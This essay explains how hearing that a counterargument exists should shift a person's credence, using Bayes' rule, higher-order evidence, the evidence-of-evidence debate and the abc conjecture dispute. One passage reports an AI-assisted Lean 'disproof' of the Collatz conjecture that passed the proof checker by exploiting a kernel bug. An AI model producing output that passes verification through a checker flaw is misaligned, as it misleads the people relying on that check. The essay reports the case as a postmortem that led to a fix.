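# When the Mere Existence of a Counterargument Should Change Belief

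## What it means to learn that a counterargument exists

A counterargument is an argument that a claim is false, or that the reasons people give for the claim do not support it. People often learn that a counterargument exists before they know what it is. They may hear from a colleague that critics have answered a book, or see a headline about a rebuttal, and many never read the counterargument. How much this news should change their minds is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief. Most of the tools for answering it come from probability theory.

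Suppose Anna is 80% sure that her town's pension fund can pay every pension it has promised up to 2060. She has read the fund's published accounts, and they look healthy to her. Then a colleague tells her that an actuarial journal has just published a strong objection to that view. The colleague knows nothing more about it, and Anna has not read it. Should she still be 80% sure?

### Arguments, counterarguments and credences

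The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which premises offer support for a conclusion. In a deductively valid argument, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true, and a valid argument with true premises is sound. Most arguments outside mathematics offer weaker support and only make their conclusions more probable.

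Arguments against a belief are usually called rebutting or undercutting, terms that come from the philosopher John Pollock. A rebutting argument supports the opposite conclusion, while an undercutting argument gives grounds to doubt that the reasons for the belief support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) illustrates both with a man who introduces himself as Fritz. A credible witness's report that his name is Leopold rebuts his claim. Learning that he is a pathological liar undercuts it, so his word no longer counts for much, but he may still be called Fritz.

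Anna's colleague has not told her which kind of objection the journal printed. It might show that the fund's debts exceed its assets, which would rebut her view. Or it might show only that the accounts assume an unrealistic rate of return, in which case she should believe whatever she would have believed without the accounts. She also does not know whether the objection has an answer. In the encyclopedia's example, it later emerges that a sworn enemy of Fritz invented the evidence that he lies, so his word counts again.

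Anna has a bare report, which means she knows that a counterargument exists but hasn't seen its content or hasn't yet examined it. She needs to know how this should affect her credence, which is her confidence in the claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Her 80% is a credence of 0.8. She can also express it as odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Her odds are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1.

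### The same sentence, three different answers

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change credences. *Bayes' rule*, an explainer on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the rule in its simplest form, in which the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio.

A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is on one hypothesis with how probable it is on another. Since counterarguments are supposed to count against claims, it is convenient to put falsehood on top:

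likelihood ratio = P(report, if the claim is false) ÷ P(report, if the claim is true)

A ratio above 1 then counts against the claim, and one divides the odds by it:

new odds = old odds ÷ likelihood ratio

To get back to a credence, divide the odds by the odds plus one. Here is Anna's case with three invented sets of figures.

| Chance of the report if the fund will fail | Chance of the report if the fund is fine | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New credence |
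|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 6 | 4 to 6 | 40% |
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 4 to 2 | 67% |
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Anna hears the same sentence from the same colleague in all three rows, but she should end up thinking that the fund will probably fail in the first row and carry on as before in the last. The first row might fit a journal that rarely prints objections and has independent actuaries check the sums, and the last might fit one that runs a critical piece on every pension fund in the country once a year, whatever state the fund is in.

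Only the ratio of the two chances in a row matters, so halving both would not change the answer. This helps because people can seldom say exactly how likely a journal was to print something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, it may be possible to set reasonable upper and lower bounds on the ratio even when the separate probabilities are vague. If Anna is confident only that the ratio lies between 1 and 2, her new credence should lie between 67% and 80%.

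### Why an argument can be news at all

Suppose now that the journal's objection contains no new facts. The author worked through the accounts that Anna has already read and concluded that the money runs out in 2051. In one sense Anna already had all this information, so it is surprisingly hard to say, within the standard theory, what she would learn by reading the article.

The difficulty is that the rules that make credences behave like probabilities require certainty about every logical truth. As Dogramaci (2018) explains, they also require a person to be at least as confident in any consequence of a statement as in the statement itself. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) show how odd this is in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, using the 87,653rd digit of pi. If that digit is a 7, then "the digit is a 7" follows from any statement, including 1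 + 1 = 2. So a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of the sum, without doing any calculation. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

If Anna were logically omniscient, she would have seen everything that follows from the accounts when she first read them. An article that only drew out their consequences would not change her credence. Merely hearing that the counterargument exists could still change it, but only as evidence of facts she lacked, for instance that the actuary had seen figures the fund never published.

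Real people do not see everything that follows from what they know. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a chess player who hears that his opponent has a checkmate available. The player already knew where the pieces stood and how the bishop moves, but he had not worked out that they allowed checkmate. The statistician Leonard Savage had asked for a theory that covers such cases. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, describe his challenge as one of representing uncertainty so that a person can learn from mere thinking or computing.

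An influential answer came from a puzzle in the history of science. For more than half a century before 1915, astronomers had known that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. When Einstein worked out that general relativity implied the observed shift, he became more confident in his theory. The philosopher Clark Glymour objected that Bayesians cannot explain this increase in confidence. If the data are already certain, their probability is 1, and it is also 1 on the assumption that the theory is true. Bayes' rule then leaves the theory's probability unchanged.

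The philosopher Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), replied that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that the theory entails the data, a fact he could learn like any other, and not because of the data themselves. To allow for this kind of learning, Garber compared Bayesian reasoning to a hand-held calculator, into which people enter only the statements that matter to their problem, rather than to a robot scientist with a complete language for every possible statement. People can enter "the theory entails the data" as a single statement, leaving out its internal logic, and give it a credence strictly between 0 and 1 without breaking the rules of probability.

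Garber added one condition to make the statement behave like an entailment. The data must have probability 1, given that the theory is true and entails the data. He proved that people can meet this condition and still be unsure about nearly all entailments.

His numerical example shows the effect. The data are certain, and the starting credences are these:

| | Theory true | Theory false |
|---|---|---|
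| Theory entails the data | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Theory does not entail the data | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The theory's probability starts at 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When the scientist learns that the entailment holds, she discards the bottom row, and the probability rises to 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 without any new observation. With other starting figures, it could rise less or not at all. Garber proved that learning of an entailment can raise confidence in a theory, and left it to historians to check whether it did so in the famous cases.

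The same calculation works for Anna in the other direction. Suppose she trusts the figures in the accounts but gives a 10% chance that, worked through properly, they rule out her view. She gives another 10% to the fund failing for reasons that the accounts do not show, and the remaining 80% to the fund being fine. Suppose also that she would have a 90% chance of hearing about a strong objection if the accounts do rule out her view, and a 30% chance otherwise. Her chance of hearing such a report was then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. Once she hears it, her credence that the accounts rule out her view rises from 10% to 0.09 ÷ 0.36 = 25%, and her credence that the fund is fine drops from 80% to 0.24 ÷ 0.36 = 67%. This drop matches the middle row of the earlier table. It happens because the report is evidence about what her own evidence supports (philosophers call this higher-order evidence),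 even though she does not know any step of the argument.

Garber's proposal has many critics. Some doubt that Einstein gained any evidence by calculating, since he only came to understand the evidence he already had more clearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* notes that one possible reply is to let people update on whatever they learn, whether or not it counts as new evidence. It also reports a more damaging argument by Bas van Fraassen that, under some weak assumptions, being unsure of a logical fact contradicts the probability rules Garber wanted to keep. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), went further and argued that no approach of this type can solve the puzzle about old data, which in his view has a straightforward classical solution.

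Most counterarguments that people meet are not deductive. In 2015, Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, and separately Jan Sprenger, extended the idea to theories that explain the data without entailing them. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these extensions are either unsound or under-motivated.

Much of this dispute is about whether Garber explained how old data can support a new theory. Anna needs only to be able to be unsure whether an argument works, and to treat news about the argument as relevant to whether it does. Van Fraassen's objection applies even to this weaker requirement, and it suggests that the probability rules can hold only approximately for people like her. But it gives her no reason to pretend that she has already seen everything the accounts imply.

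Garber's condition also has a more practical gap, since it does not determine the starting probability, such as Anna's 10%. In their theory of logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues require, among other things, that a good reasoner who knows nothing more specific go by how often similar claims are true. For a far-off digit of pi, that means about a 10% chance of a 7. Anna would have to find out how often similar objections to similar accounts have held up.

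### Two simple rules

Most people do not work out likelihood ratios when they hear of an objection. Two simpler rules are tempting: to ignore any argument they have not examined, or to lower their confidence whenever they hear that a counterargument exists.

The first has some merit. Nobody can weigh premises they have not seen, and some bad arguments are very persuasive. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl has warned that engaging with such arguments can lead people from true beliefs to false ones. The second appeals to anyone who worries about complacency. John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor Mill thought that beliefs which survive a challenge from real opponents are better grounded than those that have never faced one. This seems to imply that Anna should hold her view less firmly while a challenge to it is unanswered.

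In terms of Bayes' rule, though, each rule fixes the likelihood ratio before anyone has looked at the case. Always ignoring the report sets the ratio at 1, which would keep Anna at 80% even if the journal hardly ever printed objections to funds that were fine. Always lowering one's confidence sets it above 1, which cannot be right for reports that one was bound to hear. Anna's credence before the report has to equal the average of her possible credences after it, weighted by how likely each is. In the worked example, she had a 36% chance of hearing of an objection and dropping to 67%, and a 64% chance of hearing of none and rising to 87.5%, which average out at 80%. If she had been certain to hear of an objection, no possible rise could have balanced a drop, so her credence would have had to stay at 80%.

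The ratio can even fall below 1. If nobody bothers to publish objections to a plainly bankrupt fund, for example, then a published objection is a mildly good sign about the fund.

So a judge, meaning anyone who has to decide what to believe on the strength of such reports, has to estimate the ratio case by case. That takes the following questions, in this order, since each answer depends on the ones before it:

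1. What exactly did the report convey? "Someone disagrees" and "three actuaries checked the sums and found an error" are different pieces of evidence.
2. How often would a counterargument of that kind turn up if the claim were true, and how often if it were false?
3. Who produced the argument or chose to mention it, and would they have found something to say against the claim whatever the facts were?
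4. Does the present credence already allow for objections like this one? Anna may have settled on 80% rather than 95% because she expected actuaries to find fault with the accounts.
5. Is it worth reading the argument, given what that would cost and what depends on being right?

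## Working out what the report says

Anna's colleague told her about "a strong objection" to her view of the pension fund. The phrase could mean only that someone has an argument that the fund will fail. It could also mean that someone competent has read the argument and found it strong, that the argument has held up against people who tried to refute it, or that it is sound.

### Four reports that sound alike

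Anna should react differently to each of these. The figures below are invented and start again from her 80% credence that the fund is fine.

| What Anna hears | Chance of hearing it if the fund will fail | Chance of hearing it if the fund is fine | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has an argument that the fund will fail | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 79% |
| A competent actuary finds the argument strong | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% |
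| The argument has survived expert replies | 40% | 8% | 5 | 44% |
| The argument is sound | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | 9% |

Anyone who wants an argument against a pension fund can write one, so one is almost as likely to exist when the fund is fine as when it isn't. A competent actuary will throw out the worst arguments, and experts who reply will throw out more. Each time an expert looks for a flaw, a flawed argument becomes less likely to survive, while a good one can survive any number of attempts. An unanswered objection is therefore more credible only if somebody has tried to answer it.

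A sound argument cannot have a false conclusion, so if Anna were certain the objection was sound, she would have to be certain that the fund will fail. But she has only heard someone call it sound, and people sometimes call unsound arguments sound. The 0.5% in the table is the chance of such a mistake, and it limits how much the report can change her belief. If the objection only undercuts her reasons, its soundness would establish even less, because it would only mean that she could no longer rely on the accounts.

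Even in mathematics, this chance of error never quite reaches zero. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator de Moura (2026), explains that the file exploited a bug in the program that does the checking. The file also got past a week-old version of an independent checker, through an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, recommends some further tests before readers trust AI-generated Lean code. A report that Lean has checked a proof therefore still deserves a very high,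 but finite, likelihood ratio.

### Evidence of evidence

When Anna hears about the objection, she gets evidence that there is evidence against her view. In 2007 the philosopher Richard Feldman proposed the slogan "evidence of evidence is evidence", which seems to settle what follows from this. Eder and Brössel quote his case in *Evidence of Evidence as Higher-Order Evidence*. One detective has evidence that incriminates Lefty, and another has evidence that incriminates Righty. Each justifiably believes that their own suspect did it. Then each learns that the other has evidence against the other suspect. If the two sides are on a par, Feldman thought, both detectives should suspend judgment.

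The arithmetic supports his conclusion. Suppose exactly one of the two men is guilty, the detectives began at even odds, and each file favors its own suspect by 9 to 1. The detective with the file on Lefty is then 90% sure that he is guilty. If she learns that the other file is independent of hers and just as strong, her odds become 9 to 9, and she is back at 50% without having opened it. The words "on a par" matter a lot, because from them she knows how strong the unseen evidence is. Anna's colleague may not know how strong the journal's objection is.

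Feldman's slogan is more general than his example, and Fitelson (2011), in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*, argued against it with a card example. He counted something as evidence for a claim if it raises the claim's probability. Someone draws a card at random, and John knows which card it is. You learn only that it is black. The chance that John knows it to be the ace of spades rises from 1/52 to 1/26, so you have evidence that John has evidence (in fact, conclusive evidence) that the card is an ace. But the chance that it is an ace hasn't changed, because 4/52 equals 2/26. Learning that the card is black made the two black aces twice as likely and ruled out the two red ones.

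One might object that John was going to learn something relevant whatever the card was. Roche, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, therefore changed the game so that the dealer shows John the card only if it is the ace of spades, and otherwise John learns nothing. Hearing that the card is black then doubles the chance that John has any evidence for an ace, but it still doesn't change the chance that the card is an ace. This version is closer to Anna's situation, because she hears that there is an objection but not what it is.

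Fitelson also tried a weaker principle, on which your evidence and the other person's evidence must together support the claim. He imagined learning that Joe has a full head of white hair, while John knows Joe's exact age. The white hair makes it more likely that John knows Joe is over 35. Being over 35 makes a man more likely to be bald, but Joe's full head of hair rules out baldness.

In Feldman's final, weaker version, if you have evidence that someone else has evidence for a claim, then you have some evidence for it too, though it may be different evidence. Comesaña and Tal, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence (trivially)*, agree that Fitelson's cards don't refute this, but only because nothing could. Whatever you learn entails the weaker statement "either what I learned is true or the claim is true", and that statement supports the claim. In the card game, "the card is black or an ace"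 covers 28 cards, four of them aces, so on its own it raises the chance of an ace from 1/13 to 1/7. You have this evidence, but you also know that the card is black, so your credence should stay at 1/13. Because the principle holds even in cases like this, Anna can't use it to decide whether to change her mind.

### Attempts to repair the slogan

Tal and Comesaña, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, proposed a better version. They thought it should focus on what evidence there is rather than what evidence somebody has. If every researcher on a question announced excellent evidence for an answer but died before describing it, the announcement would still count, although nobody had the evidence any more. In Roche's card game, hearing that the card is black makes it more likely that John has proof that it is an ace. But it doesn't make it more likely that there is a true statement proving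 this, since such a statement exists only if the card is an ace.

They also had to exclude news that cancels itself, such as "there is evidence that it rained here a million years ago, but it didn't rain". To do this, they used the idea of a defeater, which is something that removes the support evidence would otherwise give. Under their principle, news is evidence for a claim if it is evidence that there is evidence for the claim and it does not defeat the support that the existence of such evidence gives the claim.

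Moretti, in *Tal and Comesaña on evidence of evidence*, objected that this still counts far too many things as evidence. If Aristotle snored, the statement "Aristotle snored and there is a mouse in my house" becomes more likely, and that statement entails that there is a mouse in my house. So Aristotle's snoring is evidence that there is evidence of a mouse, and it doesn't defeat anything, but it plainly isn't evidence of a mouse.

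In *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, McCutcheon thinks that this objection fails. The snoring makes one particular statement more likely, whereas the principle is about whether any true statement supports the claim that there is a mouse to a given degree. McCutcheon worked through a version with a 2/3 chance that Aristotle snored and an independent 1/2 chance of a mouse, and found no degree of support for which the snoring made such a statement more likely to exist.

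He then refuted the principle himself with the example of a lottery machine that releases one of five balls. The claim is that the ball is v or w, and the news is that it is w, x or y.

| Ball | Chance | Claim true? | Fits the news? | Does a true statement make the claim at least 2/3 likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1/8 | yes | no | yes |
| w | 1/8 | yes | yes | yes |
| x | 1/8 | no | yes | yes |
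| y | 2/8 | no | yes | no |
| z | 3/8 | no | no | no |

The last column's entry for ball x needs explaining. If x comes out, "the ball is v, w or x" is true, and given only that statement, the claim is 2/3 likely, even though the claim is false. If y comes out, the claim is at most 1/2 likely given only "the ball is v, w or y".

The news raises the probability that such strong evidence exists from 3/8 to 1/2. It also doesn't defeat that evidence, because if the news and the evidence both hold, the ball is w or x and the claim's probability is 1/2, up from 1/4. Tal and Comesaña's principle therefore implies that the news should support the claim. But given the news alone, the claim's probability is (1/8) ÷ (4/8) = 1/4, the same as before.

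All of the increase comes from ball x, the case in which the strong evidence is misleading. Something similar could happen if Anna hears that the journal has a new editor who loves clever contrarian articles. This news makes it more likely that a persuasive case against the fund exists, but mainly because it makes persuasive but mistaken cases more likely.

Eder and Brössel instead conclude from these failures that it is better to start from what another person knows, because almost any fact can count as evidence that there is evidence for almost anything. They describe two reports that shouldn't change your belief. In the first, you hear that Ann has evidence that Ben will come to your party, but Ben has just called you to cancel, so you know her evidence is misleading. In the second, you hear that Ann has such evidence and that she has exactly the same evidence as you, so you have already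 taken it into account. Eder and Brössel therefore require that the other person have evidence you lack, and that this evidence make that person more confident than you are. They assume for simplicity that both people would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. Anna can't assume that about an unknown actuary, but she can ask whether the actuary saw anything she didn't.

### Roche's screening-off condition

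Roche asked when evidence of evidence is guaranteed to be evidence. Let R be the report Anna hears, G the statement that there is a good argument that the fund will fail, and F the statement that it will fail. Suppose that R makes G more likely and G makes F more likely. His condition is that R must not count against F once Anna knows whether G is true:

P(F | G and R) ≥ P(F | G)

P(F | not-G and R) ≥ P(F | not-G)

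If both lines hold, R makes F more likely. The proof is short. Anna's credence in F after the report is an average over the two possibilities:

P(F | R) = P(F | G and R) × P(G | R) + P(F | not-G and R) × P(not-G | R)

By the condition, this is at least

P(F | G) × P(G | R) + P(F | not-G) × P(not-G | R)

Before the report, her credence in F was the same sum, weighted by P(G) and P(not-G). The report shifts weight from not-G to G, and F is more likely given G than given not-G, so her credence in F rises.

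Fitelson's card example does not satisfy the second line. If the card is not the ace of spades, it is one of the other 51 cards, three of which are aces. If it is also black, it is one of 25 cards, and only the ace of clubs is left. Learning that the card is black therefore lowers the chance of an ace in this case from 3/51 to 1/25, which exactly cancels the boost from the ace of spades becoming more likely.

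The earlier example of Anna meets the condition. Her chance of hearing of an objection depends only on whether the accounts rule out her view, not on whether the fund has hidden trouble. So once she knows what the accounts show, she learns nothing more about the fund from hearing of an objection.

Suppose instead that funds with hidden trouble always send lawyers to keep critics out of print, so that Anna would never hear of an objection to one of them, and that she would hear of an objection to a fine fund 45% of the time. Her other figures stay the same: a 10% chance that the accounts rule out her view, a 90% chance of hearing of an objection if they do, and an 80% chance that the fund is fine. Her chance of hearing of an objection is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.45. If she hears of one, her credence that the accounts rule out her view doubles from 10% to 20%. But she can also rule out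 hidden trouble, so the overall chance that the fund will fail stays at 20%.

In practice, Anna should ask whether hearing about the objection is good news about the fund in some other way. Often it isn't. Roche imagines that your head of department has emailed you that a meeting is at 4:30 tomorrow, and then you learn that a trusted colleague is confident that it is at 3:30 today. If you knew he had good evidence, his confidence would add nothing. If you knew his evidence fell short, his confidence would still suggest that it fell only a little short. His confidence doesn't count against a meeting today in either case, so you should take that possibility more seriously than before.

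A report that fails the condition can still be evidence. Tal and Comesaña give the example of learning that a card is either the ace of spades or the jack of clubs. This fails the second line, because if the card isn't the ace of spades, it can't be an ace. But it still raises the chance of an ace to one half. When the condition fails, Anna has to go back to the likelihood ratio to work out the total effect.

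### A new consideration or a mistake in one's reasoning

The journal's objection might rest on unpublished figures that Anna has never seen, or it might show that she added up a column wrongly. The figures would matter to anyone with a view about the fund, while the mistake would matter only to Anna and to people who relied on her sum.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Religious Disagreement* draws the distinction using Feldman's suspects, Lefty and Righty. A detective stays up all night with the evidence and concludes that Lefty is guilty, then learns that people who do this reason unreliably. This gives her a reason to doubt her conclusion. But what she learned is no more likely to be true if Righty is guilty than if Lefty is, and a colleague who had slept well could ignore it.

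The standard example of such higher-order evidence involves a pilot. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, Aisha is flying a small plane and works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that correct reasoning from her readings would make it 99% likely either that she has enough fuel or that she doesn't. Her calculation is correct. Then she notices her altitude and realizes that she may be short of oxygen, which impairs reasoning while leaving people feeling clear-headed. Pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

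Many philosophers think Aisha should become much less confident. If there is a 50% chance that she calculated correctly, her credence that she has enough fuel should be 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 50%. If pilots at her altitude were right 80% of the time, it should be about 79%. Setting off across the Pacific in reliance on the original 99% would be reckless. It would also be odd for her to argue that the low oxygen can't have affected her because she got the right answer, when that answer is what is in doubt. For this reason, philosophers such as Adam Elga and David Christensen think she has to set her calculation aside when she judges how reliable it is.

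Others think her original reasoning can stand, because the oxygen level in the cabin doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank, and the readings still support the conclusion that she has enough. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio adds that it is hard to state a rule for giving way to such warnings. Any rule of the form "follow your evidence unless you have reason to doubt your reasoning" could itself come under doubt, and would then need its own exception. If some rule has to hold whatever warnings arrive, it might as well be the ordinary rule of believing what the evidence supports.

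Philosophers who think Aisha may still rely on her reasoning disagree about what else she should believe. Michael Titelbaum and Declan Smithies defend versions of the view that she should believe both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence supports this. Lasonen-Aarnio and Timothy Williamson, among others, would let her stay confident about the fuel while doubting that her evidence supports that confidence. Sophie Horowitz objects that this second view would allow absurd reasoning. After a series of such flights, Aisha could judge every conclusion she still believed to be correct, and infer that thin air had never impaired her.

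Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield also point out that people who reasoned perfectly will become less accurate if they lower their confidence. But people who reasoned badly can feel just as sure. Unless Anna has a separate reason to think that she read the accounts correctly, she does better to lower her confidence, by an amount that depends on how often people like her misread such accounts.

If she would have been 60% sure of the fund without the accounts, news of an unspecified mistake can lower her confidence from 80% back toward 60%. To drop to 40%, she would need some evidence about which way the mistake went.

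### The dispute over the abc conjecture

In September 2018, many mathematicians had to decide how to judge an objection they could not check. Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University had published a huge series of papers online in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The conjecture is about sums of whole numbers with no common factor, such as 3 + 125 = 128. The different primes that divide these three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30. Roughly, the conjecture is that the sum is rarely much larger than this product.

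Quanta Magazine's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture* (2018) reported that Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Goethe University Frankfurt had found what Stix called a "serious, unfixable gap" in the proof. They had traveled to Kyoto that March to discuss the proof with Mochizuki, who maintained that it was not flawed.

A mathematician in another field may be able to follow neither the proof nor the objection. She first has to notice that Scholze and Stix undercut the proof and did not rebut the conjecture. If she had been 50% sure that the proof worked, and would have been 80% sure of the conjecture without the proof, her credence in the conjecture was 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90%. Suppose also that two specialists of this standing, after talking to the author, would report an unfixable gap 50% of the time if the proof fails and 5% of the time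 if it works. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so her credence in the proof falls from 50% to 9%, but her credence in the conjecture falls only from 90% to about 82%.

Mochizuki's denial should hardly change these figures, since he would probably have defended his proof either way. She might learn more from the content of his reply. In his blog post *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof*, Peter Woit of Columbia University gave what he described as a non-expert opinion that Mochizuki did not effectively address the objections. Someone who can't judge a proof may still be able to see whether a reply addresses the point in dispute, though this is weaker evidence than a specialist's verdict.

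Joshi (2025) takes a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*. He argues that the proof needs many different versions of a certain mathematical structure, and that Mochizuki never adequately established that he had more than one. Joshi thinks that Scholze and Stix recognized this problem but wrongly concluded that many such structures cannot exist. So he agrees with them that the proof is incomplete, but disagrees that the gap is unfixable. His agreement is some evidence of a gap, because he rejects their overall conclusion. It is limited evidence, because he had read their work and has his own program for getting around the problem. Our mathematician should lower her credence in the published proof a little further, and raise her credence that it can be repaired.

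Mathematicians still had not widely accepted Mochizuki's proof as of March 2026, according to Lenz's *What is the status of the ABC conjecture in 2026?* (2026), a machine-written summary. The journal that published the proof belongs to his own institute in Kyoto, so its approval is weaker evidence than usual.

A finished Lean proof of the abc conjecture could change this by giving outsiders something close to a report of soundness, as long as someone confirmed that the formal statement really was the conjecture. Mochizuki (2025) described progress toward formalizing his theory in Lean, and a proof's length is less of an obstacle than it once was. In September 2026, as Xena's *FLT* (2026) recounts, an internal Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose original proof is long and difficult. If no Lean proof of abc appears as formalization gets easier, its absence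 will gradually count against Mochizuki's argument too. It should count only modestly at first, since anyone who formalizes the theory will have to specify the structures that the two sides disagree about.

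## Estimating how often a counterargument would exist anyway

Once Anna has worked out what her colleague told her, she needs to know how often people raise objections of that kind against healthy funds. This is the false-alarm rate, the chance that such a counterargument would turn up even if the claim were true. It is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. The numerator, the chance of hearing the report if the fund will fail, can't be more than 100%, so the ratio can't be more than 1 divided by the false-alarm rate. If half of all healthy funds attract objections like this one, the ratio is at most 2, and Anna's confidence should not drop below 67%. If nine in ten do, it should not drop below 78%.

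The false-alarm rate is higher when people accept weak arguments, because a flawed objection is easier to write than a good one. It is also higher in subjects where claims are hard to test. If an engineer wrongly objects that a bridge can't carry forty tons, a load test will show the mistake. Nobody can run such a test on a forecast about the pension fund in 2060, so a mistaken objection to it can circulate for decades. The rate also rises with the number of people looking for objections.

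### Many searchers

Suppose that n people look for an objection to the fund, independently of one another, and that each has a chance q of finding one. Each then has a chance 1 − q of finding nothing. Because the searches are independent, the chance that all of them find nothing is (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one person finds an objection is the remainder:

P(at least one objection) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

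Let q be 0.3 if the fund will fail and 0.05 if it is fine. Anna again starts at 80% and hears only that somebody has found an objection.

| People searching | Chance of an objection if the fund will fail | Chance of an objection if the fund is fine | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% | 6 | 40% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% | 2.4 | 62% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.4% | 1.006 | 80% |

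Each of the hundred searchers is as good as the single searcher at telling sound funds from unsound ones. But even if the fund is sound, at least one of the hundred will almost certainly object by mistake, so Anna learns next to nothing from hearing that somebody objects.

Anna would learn more from hearing how many people objected than from hearing only that somebody had found a problem. If exactly one of ten searchers found an objection, the likelihood ratio is about 0.38, which favors the fund by 2.6 to 1. A failing fund would have drawn three objections on average, so a single one is reassuring. Two objections count against the fund by about 3 to 1, and three by about 25 to 1. Anna should therefore ask her colleague how many people looked and how many of them objected.

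A higher standard also helps. Suppose the journal checks every sum before printing, which cuts q to 0.01 for a healthy fund and to 0.25 for a failing one. With ten searchers, the likelihood ratio rises from 2.4 to almost 10. With a hundred, it is only 1.6, so a strict standard can't make up for an unlimited number of attempts.

### When a search finds nothing

The same model can be used to calculate how much Anna should learn from a search that finds no counterargument. Ten searchers will all find nothing 59.9% of the time if the fund is fine (0.95^10), but only 2.8% of the time if it will fail (0.7^10). This result is therefore about 21 times as likely if the fund is fine, and would raise Anna's credence that it is fine from 80% to almost 99%. With one searcher, finding nothing is only 1.36 times as likely if the fund is fine.

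Logic textbooks usually treat this kind of reasoning as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares the textbook argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proven they don't with the argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects. The second can be a good argument. On the paper's Bayesian account, its strength depends on how plausible the conclusion was beforehand, how often the tests detect a harmful drug (their sensitivity) and how often they clear a safe one (their selectivity). If the prior odds are even and the test is informative, a positive result is more convincing than a negative one when selectivity is higher than sensitivity.

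That explains why silence becomes more informative than an objection when many people search. A single searcher objects to 30% of failing funds and 5% of healthy ones, so Anna learns more from an objection than from silence. With ten searchers, at least one objects to 97% of failing funds, but also to 40% of healthy ones, so she learns more from silence.

She also needs to know whether the search was complete. In an example from Hahn and colleagues, the organizer of a staff picnic mentions that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. If everybody has replied, Smith is coming, but if nobody has replied yet, the remark is no reason to expect him. Similarly, the fact that nobody has found a hole in the accounts is weak evidence that they are sound if nobody has opened them.

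People seem to have some intuition for this. In one of the paper's experiments, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues and rated, from 0 to 10, how convinced one of the characters should be. Arguments from positive evidence averaged 4.53 and arguments from negative evidence 4.27, a much smaller gap than the one between reliable sources (5.58) and unreliable ones (3.21). In another experiment, students gave 6.16 out of 10 to the inference that a book was on the shelf because the library's catalogue did not list it as absent. This inference has the same form as the argument about ghosts, but library catalogues are fairly complete.

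### How far to trust the independence assumption

The formula shouldn't be taken literally for large groups. If a hundred searchers all found nothing, it would favor the fund by about 18 trillion to 1, which is more confidence than anyone should have in a pension fund. Actuaries learn from the same textbooks, work from the same accounts and read one another's reports, so their searches overlap. If ten of them used exactly the same method, they would all succeed or all fail, so Anna should count them as one. An objection would then have a ratio of 6, and silence would favor the fund by only 1.36 to 1. Real groups fall somewhere between full overlap and none, so an objection from somewhere in the group should count for more than the formula implies, and silence for less.

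Searchers can also fail together because the problem is too hard for all of them. This possibility is important in a related argument from the philosophy of physics. Physicists sometimes trust a theory partly because long efforts to find an alternative have failed. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, proved that such a failure can be evidence that a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. They treat the number of possible alternatives and the difficulty of the problem as unknown, and assume the following:

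- For someone who already knew the number of alternatives, the failure to find one would carry no further information about the theory. (This is a stricter version of Roche's screening-off condition.)
- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
- Having more alternatives to find never makes failure more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
- Having more alternatives never makes it more likely that the theory is adequate.
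- At least two different numbers of alternatives are possible, and the smaller one makes both failure and the theory's adequacy more likely.

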